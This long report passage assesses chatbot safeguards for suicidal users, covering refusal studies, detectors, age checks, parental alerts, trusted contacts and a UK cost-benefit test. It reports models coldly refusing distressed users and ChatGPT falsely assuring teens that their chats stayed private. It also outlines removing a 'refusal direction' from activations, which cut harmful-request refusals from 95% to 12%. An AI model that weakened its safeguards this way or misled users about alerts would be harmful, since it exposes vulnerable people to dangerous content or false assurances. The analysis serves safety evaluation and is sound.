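Eight models replied to three sets of social media posts: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model received the posts under four conditions: alone, with a label identifying their suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the label and the protocol. Another AI model then checked every reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving wrong information.

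When the models received only the post, three of them produced most of the refusals. Depending on the set of posts, Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28%, Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3% to 7%. Faults were far more widespread, appearing in 18% to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model. Inattention was the main problem, but refusal also contributed.

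Adding the label made models answer more often but no more safely. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also got significantly worse, and none got significantly better. On the posts from X, Gemma-3-27B overlooked distress less often with the label, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The errors included unreliable or irrelevant support services and unwarranted advice to escalate.

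The protocol worked much better. For each of three levels of concern, it sets out how the model should acknowledge what the person has written, when to ask about immediate safety, and how to direct them to support. It significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the label and the protocol, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty. The protocol alone achieved most of that improvement.

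To find out why models refuse these posts, Goel and colleagues looked at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, d, associated with refusal. They had left suicide and self-harm out of these requests, yet the direction still predicted which suicidal posts Phi and Llama would refuse. They then removed it from each activation h:

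h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

Here d̂ is d scaled to a length of one, and the formula subtracts the part of h that lies along d̂. Phi's refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 12%, and its explicit refusals of suicidal posts almost disappeared. But on a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, the share of its replies that were faulty rose from 45% to 71%, and fewer replies mentioned the risk of suicide.

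A provider should not try to fix cold refusals by weakening refusal in general, because that would make dangerous information easier to get and might make the other replies worse. The protocol seems to work mainly by changing how the model replies once it engages. When the researchers gave Phi the protocol but restored the part of the refusal signal that the protocol had suppressed, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but faulty replies stayed below 4%.

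The study is limited evidence about deployed chatbots. Most of the models were small, and they answered single posts instead of holding conversations. The same research group wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a model that followed the protocol was likely to score well. Nobody knows whether the people who wrote the posts would have found the replies helpful.

Even so, a protocol is only about a page of instructions, which a provider can add without retraining the model, and the possible gain is large. A provider with no such instructions would have a weak defence unless its own tests showed that its model did as well without them. Providers should also check how the instructions affect ordinary conversations, which the study did not cover.

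OpenAI already trains its models to withhold harmful detail and answer whatever they safely can, a method it calls "safe completions". Google's Gemini policy, as Saltz and Leibowicz summarised it in February 2026, was more restrictive. If the system classified a message as highly likely to concern self-harm or suicide, it redirected the user to crisis resources and ended the conversation. A provider that does this would have to show why it could not withhold the harmful details and continue the conversation.

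### Detectors and the meaning of a flag

Anthropic's automatic detector on claude.ai looks for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with crisis services. OpenAI uses detectors to block replies that break its rules, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some replies had got past this block, usually because the detector had underestimated how serious they were.

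Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but the extra false alarms matter because so few users are at risk. The imaginary detector described earlier catches 90% of the 0.15% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so only about one in eight of its flags is correct. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. With that many users, the detector would flag about 10.2 million people a week, of whom 1.2 million would be at risk, and miss another 135,000 who were. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.14% of the other users instead of 1%.

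Whether one in eight is good enough depends on what the flag triggers. If it shows a small banner beside the reply, seven people see something irrelevant for each person who may need it, which seems acceptable. If it ends the conversation, seven people lose their chat for no reason. If it calls in a member of staff, the provider has to pay for someone to look at all eight.

Automatic hotline messages can do some harm. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complained that these messages interrupted their autobiographical conversations and worsened their distress and anger. The user suggested that the system distinguish someone describing their past from someone in a crisis. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but a provider can measure it by asking a sample of users what they thought of the message.

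A provider can also have a slower, more careful model recheck the flagged conversations. Suppose this second model keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. About 55% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of the users at risk. The provider could show the banner after the first check and save anything more intrusive for conversations flagged by both. These figures hold only if the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes, and two detectors trained on similar data probably would repeat some of them.

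Routing moves a flagged conversation to a different model. In 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. Routing lets a provider use a more careful model for a small share of conversations without paying to run it for everyone. OpenAI's estimated 65% reduction in substandard self-harm replies covers the retrained model and the added safeguards together, so the effect of routing alone can't be worked out from that figure.

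The most capable model may be the wrong one to transfer a conversation to. In OpenAI's long simulated chats, Sol would have been a worse choice than the cheaper Terra. The system should also send instructions with the conversation, because Goel and colleagues found that a label alone could make replies worse.

Detection and training can each make up for some of the other's failures. The mental health chatbot Ash gave crisis resources in nearly all the risky conversations that its detector was found to have missed. Similarly, a separate detector can catch a bad reply after a user has persuaded the model to give one. A provider with only one of these layers should explain why it does not need the other. Building a detector may be too much for a small company, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that Meta offers developers a ready-made safety model, Llama Guard, with a category for suicide and self-harm.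 Such a tool makes it much harder to argue that detection costs too much.

### Risk that builds over long or separate chats

A message may look harmless until someone reads it beside what the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. By October the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The July 2026 scores come from a different test, but they suggest that the problem remains.

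OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two further measures. The company trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of warning signs from earlier in the conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. A specialised model writes these notes only in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create the notes and how long ChatGPT should consider them.

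In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates with these figures, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The second would still leave 70% of responses unsafe. An assessor should ask for the actual rates, particularly since GPT-5.5 did badly in the Oxford researchers' independent test of distress spread across a conversation.

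The main drawbacks of these notes for users are the loss of privacy and the consequences of mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note wrongly records that someone has planned suicide, the chatbot may treat them as a danger to themselves for as long as the note lasts. A provider that keeps such notes should have a way to find and correct errors. The notes seem to have little effect on the quality of ordinary conversations, since OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

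Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also sustain a user's delusions from one conversation to the next and deepen dependence on the chatbot. A provider that already remembers conversations to make its chatbot more engaging has therefore added a risk, and has also paid for much of the technology needed to notice a user's decline. If its companion chatbot remembers the name of a user's dog but not that the user talked about suicide last week, the provider can't easily argue that tracking risk would be too expensive or intrusive. A service that deletes every conversation when it ends has a better argument for not tracking risk between conversations, though it should still track risk within each one.

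Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that they handled it better when it was explicit. A provider that tests only clear statements of intent therefore misses the conversations in which tracking context would help most.

### Crisis-line referrals

A referral helps only if the user notices it, contacts the service, gets through and benefits from the conversation. The evidence is better for the last step than for the early ones. Studies of helplines generally find that callers are less distressed by the end of a call. But few of these studies have a comparison group, and the callers had already decided to seek help, unlike many chatbot users who see a helpline number.

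Search engines have long displayed crisis numbers, which shows that this is practicable on a very large scale, but not that people who see a number call it or that fewer of them die.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe several reasons why people do not call helplines. Some do not know that helplines exist, and one clear referral may be valuable to them. Others fear that a call will bring the police or lead to involuntary hospital treatment. Repeating the number will not ease that fear, so the chatbot should also offer something else, such as help with contacting a friend. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a warm handoff worked significantly better than an electronic referral, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it shows a crisis number.

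The provider can at least make the referral accurate and useful. Anthropic takes the services in its banner from ThroughLine, a company with a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. This avoids relying on the model to generate phone numbers, where an error could send someone to a line that no longer works. Anthropic now also offers users a short digital safety plan, which partly addresses clinicians' objection to giving only a phone number. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, counted Claude's crisis resources among its strengths but still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

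Referral takes so little effort that thin evidence is not a good reason to leave it out after a clear disclosure. The thin evidence does matter when a provider presents referral as its main safeguard, or claims that showing the number more often will make users safer.

### Break reminders

A break reminder suggests that the user pause during a long session. It is meant to counter gradual isolation, which no single reply causes. OpenAI introduced these reminders for very long ChatGPT sessions in 2025, and its September 2026 safety report lists them among its protections for teenagers. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

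OpenAI has described the reminders but has not reported whether people who see them stop, or whether they feel less lonely a month later. Reminders could plausibly help, but a user can dismiss one in a second and carry on. A provider could test their effect by showing them at different intervals to randomly chosen groups of adults. This would be far easier to justify than an experiment with crisis replies, because nobody would have to receive a reply the researchers believed harmful.

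A cheerful reminder to take a break could harm someone who has just admitted feeling suicidal, because it may sound like a dismissal. When a detector has flagged the conversation, the system should hold the reminder back and let the chatbot encourage the user to contact someone instead.

Reminders cost almost nothing to build, although a company that earns money from long sessions may lose some revenue if they work. A provider that leaves them out could point to the lack of evidence for them, but this defence would be better for a general assistant that people use for a few minutes than for a companion chatbot that people talk to all evening. For minors in California, the provider must include reminders.

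### Ending the conversation

A provider can stop a chatbot from giving more bad replies by ending the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz object that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself harm them, because it effectively abandons them. The person may have told nobody else, and may conclude that talking about suicide makes people leave. Clinicians try to stay in contact until someone else can take over.

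The chain of risk shows when this objection is decisive. If f, h and b now refer to the next reply, and c is the harm of being cut off, ending the conversation reduces the expected harm only if:

f × h > (1 − f) × b + c

If one reply in ten fails, ending the conversation is better than continuing only if a failing reply does more than nine times as much harm as a good reply does good, and that assumes being cut off does no harm. If half the replies fail, the harm of a failing reply only has to exceed the good a good reply does plus twice the harm of being cut off. A rule that ends every conversation at the first mention of suicide is the hardest to defend, because the chatbot may still be replying well at that point. A provider has a stronger case for ending a particular conversation when it can see that the conversation has gone badly wrong.

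Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end conversations, intended for rare and extreme cases. According to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*, the company developed the feature while exploring whether AI models might have welfare of their own. Anthropic told Claude not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm, so a provider can't cite it as a precedent for ending conversations with suicidal users.

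When a conversation has gone wrong, the provider can usually do something milder than end it, such as block the dangerous reply and pass the conversation to another model with a clinician-written protocol. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the troubled conversations it took over. Before ending a conversation with someone in crisis, a provider should be able to show that a handover would not work. If it does end the conversation, it should leave the crisis contacts on the screen and let the user start again.

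## Judge the safeguards around the user

A provider can also protect users with measures outside the conversation. It can check their age, tell a parent or friend that they may be in danger, have staff call for help, or withdraw a model that keeps failing them. No chatbot company appears to have published evidence that any of these measures reduces self-harm. The available data mostly show whether a measure activates when it should, so an assessor has to weigh how plausible its benefit is against its drawbacks.

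### Telling children from adults

Limits for minors protect only the minors the provider can identify. There are four common ways to do it:

| Method | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | A date of birth | A child can type any date |
| Age prediction | Nothing extra, because software analyses how they use the account | A new account offers little to analyse |
| Face estimate | A live selfie | Least reliable for people close to 18 |
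| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | Some adults have none or won't share it |

Identity documents are harder to fake than a typed date of birth, but a provider that asks every user for one will lose some adults who came because they could talk anonymously.

OpenAI first uses software to estimate a user's age. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) says the software considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. If the software estimates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT switches them to its version for teenagers. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth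 or an age estimate, but not the images.

The Decoder reported that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, 12 million would be using the adult version. The real number may be lower, because some teenagers give their true age when they sign up.

There seems to be no public figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 900 million adults, the teenage version would hold 45 million adults and 88 million minors, so about two-thirds of its users would be minors. That is far better than the imaginary suicide detector, which was correct in only one flag out of eight, because children are a much larger share of users than people at risk are.

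The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies, found a more basic weakness in an independent test. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the institute's testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned middle-school homework and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but it did not move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

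This fits badly with OpenAI's promise to default to the safer version when it is unsure. It doesn't refute the 12% figure, since a week may be too short for the software to learn much about an account. A provider could switch users to the safer version whenever they plainly say they are under 18. This would also switch some adults who were joking or writing dialogue, but they could correct the mistake with a selfie.

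An adult mistakenly placed in the version for minors loses access to romantic role play, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm, which matters to a novelist or someone writing about their own past. They presumably also lose the option to name a trusted contact, which OpenAI offers only to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users resent having to give more personal details to correct the company's error.

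A child using the adult version doesn't get the limits on role play. A child can also lose the parental controls and alerts later, because ChatGPT removes them if it classifies a teenager with a linked parent account as having turned 18, though it notifies the parent.

How much these errors matter for self-harm depends on whether the teenage version responds better in a crisis. The institute tested teenagers' accounts before OpenAI launched that version in August 2026, then repeated the same prompts after the launch. ChatGPT encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult more often in the second test. But among the prompts that clinicians thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, so the new version may not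 have caused these declines. Still, a provider can't assume that a child is safer merely because the system classified them correctly.

A companion service would struggle to defend asking only for a date of birth, since better age checks are already on the market and Australia's codes require the riskiest services to use appropriate ones. A general assistant has a reasonable case for predicting a user's age first and asking for proof only when an adult disputes the result.

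### Keeping minors away from companion chat

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company first limited their chat to two hours a day and then reduced the limit to zero, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. eSafety notes that minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. A lonely teenager is much less able to confide in a guided story than in a character who will discuss anything at any hour.

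The main argument for the ban is that companion chatbots, including Character.AI's, did badly in the simulations by Liao and colleagues. The ban prevents harmful conversations with every minor it actually excludes, however they word their messages.

Some of those minors will have gone elsewhere, and nobody seems to have counted them. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reported their unhappiness, but not what they did next. They may have gone back to their friends, lied about their age or joined a rival that asks only for a date of birth. Where they went matters because, in the same simulations, Replika did almost as badly as Character.AI, while GPT-5.5 did far better. A teenager might therefore gain a lot by moving to a general assistant but little by moving to another companion chatbot.

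The benefit also depends on how well the age checks work. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's planned age checks, although child safety advocates praised the ban. The company could have learned more by asking departing users where they planned to go and, with their parents' consent, surveying volunteers a few months later. That would have cost little compared with the revenue it gave up.

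A provider can instead keep minors and make the chatbot less like a companion. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The institute found that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role play, but its answers in conversations about friendship were no better after the launch than before. Unlike removing a feature, a rule about tone works only if the model follows it in every reply. A companion service that admits minors should therefore have test results showing that its limits work, because a large competitor has shown that excluding them is possible.

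### Alerting a parent

ChatGPT's parental alerts work only after a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and how a small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert briefly describes the concern but includes none of the conversation. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, but thinks this is better than staying silent.

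Alerts to parents have apparently become faster. At the launch in September 2025, Bitdefender reported that OpenAI would try to reach parents within a few hours. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. An hour may still be too long, because some people act within minutes of deciding to harm themselves.

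The larger problem is alerts that never arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even though the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, some for up to an hour. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts.

The figure of two alerts from 450 prompts is less informative than it looks, because one alert may be enough for a whole conversation and child psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The new accounts are better evidence, but there were few of them. If 13 accounts, for example, produced no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as 21%.

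OpenAI objected that much of the testing came before the full launch, and that identity checks can delay the linking of accounts by several hours. The checks are meant to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, which is a good reason for a delay. But Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The test can't show whether the software missed these conversations or the reviewers decided against an alert, but OpenAI could find out from its records.

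The company's account of the delay is also confusing. Its spokesperson said the delay occurs when a parent asks to link the accounts, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that alerts may take up to a few hours to start after linking. A parent who links the accounts because they are frightened tonight needs to know when the alerts begin, and a short message on the screen would tell them.

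Even a perfect detector cannot alert a parent who has not signed up. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many teenagers have a linked parent. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought theirs did. If both answers are accurate, the parents of at least a fifth of teenage users don't know they need the controls. FOSI, a family online safety group, found that families were more likely to have household rules about devices than to use technical controls. The teenager also has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, though the parent then gets a notification.

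Suppose, for illustration, that one at-risk teenager in ten has a linked parent, the software and reviewers together recognise 60% of serious cases, and two-thirds of the parents respond helpfully. The alerts would then help 4% of at-risk teenagers. Perfect detection would raise this to just under 7%, while linking half of the teenagers would raise it to 20%. An assessor should therefore ask what share of teenagers actually have a linked parent before giving weight to improvements in detection.

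Alerts can also do harm. A teenager who knows that a parent may be alerted might stop confiding in the chatbot, and might have nobody else to tell. If alerts go out in half of the serious cases among teenagers who keep confiding, and each alert does as much good as a teenager loses by going silent, alerts do more good than harm only while fewer than a third of teenagers with linked accounts go silent. Nobody has published the share who do. A provider could estimate it by checking whether disclosures fall after teenagers link their accounts, and how many unlink them after an alert.

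The chatbot should also give users accurate information about the alerts. A Common Sense Media director said that ChatGPT told testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations. If that happens on a linked account, a real teenager could disclose a crisis believing it will stay private, then learn otherwise from an anxious parent. The provider should correct this whatever it thinks of alerts in general, because the fix only requires changing what the chatbot says about privacy.

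The parent may also be the reason for the distress. If a teenager is being abused, or their family would throw them out for being gay, an alert could make home more dangerous. Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects some privacy, but a parent who learns of "self-harm" will usually ask why. OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian. In August 2025 it was exploring letting teenagers choose an emergency contact, with parental oversight, but the Trusted Contact feature it later launched is for adults. A safer design would let reviewers withhold an alert when the conversation suggests danger at home, and direct the teenager to a child protection service instead.

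A provider that lets teenagers use its chatbot and already detects crises would need a good reason not to alert a responsible adult. The possibility that an alert could lead to harm at home is a reason to design alerts carefully, but it would not justify having none for the many teenagers with supportive parents.

### Letting adults choose a contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults that avoids much of the privacy problem. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. Trained people then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that asks them to check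 in with the user and includes none of the chat.

The feature is closer to a clinician's safety plan than to surveillance, because the user chooses the contact in advance and hears about an alert before the contact does. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted to set up a contact while they were thinking clearly.

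The people most in need of a nominated contact may be the least likely to choose one. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts is also unlikely to nominate a friend in the settings.

Users also have to know that the menu exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT had not told its reporter or several other users about the feature. It did not come up when a producer created a new account, and when she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It is hard to see a reason not to add a single screen during sign-up, which would reach people before a crisis, as one suicide prevention researcher recommended to NPR.

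The closest outcome evidence comes from a trial that didn't involve chatbots. Cheryl King's team at the University of Michigan studied 448 teenagers who had been hospitalized because they were suicidal. Half nominated adults to support them after they went home. Over the next 11 to 14 years, 2 people in that group died, compared with 13 in the group that had usual care. These numbers are small and include deaths from causes other than suicide. King's team also trained the adults and phoned them regularly for three months, whereas a trusted contact gets a message and a link to guidance. The trial makes it more plausible that chosen supporters can save lives, but it did not test sending them an alert.

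A small company with no staff to review cases could defend leaving this feature out, because unreviewed alerts would frighten many contacts unnecessarily. It could still let the user save a friend's number and offer to open a message to that friend in a crisis, which requires no reviewers.

### Reviewers and emergency services

Human review is the expensive part of these systems. If each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer who spends 30 hours a week on reviews can complete 180. Checking all of the roughly 1.2 million at-risk ChatGPT users each week would then take about 6,700 reviewers. If the software also passed on the false alarms from the hypothetical detector described earlier, it would take almost 57,000. A team of 100 could handle 18,000 cases a week, and would need spare capacity at night to meet a one-hour target.

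OpenAI says its review team is small, so the team can review only a fraction of these users. It describes this review for accounts with a linked parent or a trusted contact, whom the reviewers can alert. For other users, a reviewer who finds an emergency can do little beyond calling the police or an ambulance.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. A month later it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives a more recent total for referrals, but these concern violence, and OpenAI supplied no earlier figure for comparison. The company has not made public how often, if ever, it has called for help over self-harm.

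Critics compare this with the duties of therapists. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* notes that a woman told ChatGPT about her suicidal plans, and that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask further questions and usually has the patient's address, while a chatbot company may have only an email address and a conversation that could be fiction.

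Crisis lines have more relevant experience, because they also talk to strangers at a distance. Fewer than 2% of calls to 988, the American crisis line, involve emergency services, and its counsellors are supposed to seek the caller's agreement first. Trans Lifeline, which serves transgender callers, won't call the police without consent, because many of its callers fear them. An unwanted visit can end in injury or forced hospital treatment, and can make the person unwilling to tell anyone again. But a visit may also save someone who has already harmed themselves and can't or won't ask for help.

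The scale would be new as well. If emergency services were called for only 0.2% of the 1.2 million, a tenth of the upper limit for 988, they would receive 2,400 extra calls a week, many without a location. On this evidence, a provider can defend not routinely calling the police about adults. It would have more trouble defending having no procedure for the rare case where a reviewer reads that someone is dying and knows where that person is. It could also offer to connect the user to a crisis line with one tap, which brings in a trained person without overriding the user.

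### Withdrawing a model

A provider can also remove a hazard by changing or withdrawing the model that creates it. OpenAI has done both with GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and tendency to agree. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering, then reversed it within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for everyone, but many users protested, and OpenAI quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date.

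There was a safety case for withdrawing GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, and the October update widened the gap. Withdrawal also reaches every user at once, even those who would never link a parent or name a friend. But it does not guarantee a safe replacement, as the uneven scores of later models show.

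The users who objected most strongly had treated GPT-4o as a friend, a partner or a confidant. They kept their old conversations, but a different model now answered, often in a cooler tone. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If half of its 900 million weekly users came on a given day, 0.1% would be 450,000 people, and they were probably among the users most attached to the model. The change could have felt like a bereavement to someone who confided in nothing else.

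It is unknown whether self-harm rose or fell among them, but OpenAI is well placed to find out. Free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025, while subscribers could keep it for another six months. The company could compare heavy users in the two groups, adjusting for other differences, to see whether signs of suicidal thinking became more or less common after people lost the model.

OpenAI could hardly have argued in August that withdrawing the model was impracticable, because it had just withdrawn it. Its best argument for restoring the model was the distress of dependent users, and the strength of that argument depends partly on whether their loss counts as part of the sacrifice. But delaying withdrawal for their sake is easier to defend if the provider uses the time to prepare them. It could stop new users from choosing the old model, give existing users a final date months ahead, let them try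 the replacement with a warmer style, and watch for signs of crisis as the date approaches. Character.AI gave its teenage users four weeks' notice and a shrinking daily allowance. GPT-4o's subscribers kept the model for six more months, but they had only two weeks' notice of the final date.

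## Weigh the cost of a further safeguard against the risk

A provider that already follows good practice still has to consider what else it could do. Under the British test, it must adopt a further safeguard unless

C > D × B

where, as before, C is the sacrifice, B the value of the risk reduction and D the disproportion factor. Inspectors often divide the cost by the benefit and compare the result with D, which is the same test. A provider can't use this calculation to avoid good practice, or a legal duty that has no cost exception.

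HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the rule to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 prices, HSE values the deaths and injuries averted at £9,283. The company might have to spend up to 10 times that, about £93,000, to eliminate the risk, and HSE thinks a higher multiple is unlikely. The sum is small for 20 lives because the explosion has only a one in 4,000 chance of happening in those 25 years. A chatbot presents the opposite problem, because dangerous conversations are routine and the harm each one adds is small or unknown.

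### How large the factor can be

HSE has no formula for D. The numbers in use come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. According to ONR, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is higher. HSE records that its nuclear and major-hazard inspectors adopted these or similar figures as rules of thumb.

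HSE's documents differ on the top of the range. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, sets the factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for risks that are almost broadly acceptable. At the boundary with unacceptable risk it sets a minimum of 10, which is close to the maximum in the checklist. HSE's withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, about major industrial accidents, said only that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested" and that how the factor changes with risk was still unclear. For pipeline operators, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 to any member company that has not set its own.

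For a chatbot, the factor depends on whose risk the assessor considers. HSE looks at the people most exposed, not the average user, whose added risk is probably tiny and would suggest a factor of 1 or 2. Suppose an at-risk user's chance of dying by suicide is about 150 in 100,000 a year, ten times the American average. A chatbot that raised this by 7% would add roughly one in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public and calls for a factor of at least 10.

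HSE also wants the judgement to reflect society's greater aversion to accidents that kill many people at once. This doesn't justify a factor above 10 for a chatbot, since even a faulty update used by millions would contribute to separate deaths over weeks or months. However, HSE's major-hazard inspectors may take account of vulnerable groups, and the withdrawn guidance let them raise the factor where many children were nearby. Ten seems a fair starting point for users at risk. HSE expects a company to justify using a smaller factor.

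### The even balance in American negligence law

American courts have a similar formula, equivalent to the British test with a factor of 1. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depends on whether the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. In the letters used above, an owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if C < B.

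With a factor of 10, a British duty holder must adopt a safeguard that costs £5 million and prevents £1 million worth of harm, while an American company could leave it out without being negligent under Hand's formula. American juries rarely do this arithmetic, because judges usually ask them whether the company took reasonable care. The formula still matters to a provider with users in both countries. Its American lawyers may calculate for a negligence claim that a safeguard was not worth its cost, and a British inspector may conclude from the same numbers that the provider should have adopted it.

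### What a prevented death is worth

To work out B, the assessor needs the value of preventing a fatality. This value applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

In November 2026 HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* put the cost to society of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, including lost output, insurance and legal costs. UKOPA adjusts HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for inflation and gets about £2.5 million, which it treats as a minimum. An assessor could use either figure for a chatbot, since the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many deaths a safeguard prevents. HSE's 2003 table doubled the value for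 deaths from cancer but gave no separate figure for suicide.

The benefit of a safeguard also includes the injuries it would prevent. HSE's current figure for a workplace injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more is £45,600, and self-harm that leads to a hospital stay is at least as serious as many of these injuries.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption.

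| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Weekly users | 10 million |
| Share at risk in any week | 0.15%, borrowed from OpenAI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT |
| Cost of the safeguard | £5 million a year |
| Fall in the share of at-risk users who get a failing reply in a given week | 5 percentage points |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £2 million, rounded down from HSE's figure |
| Disproportion factor | 10 |

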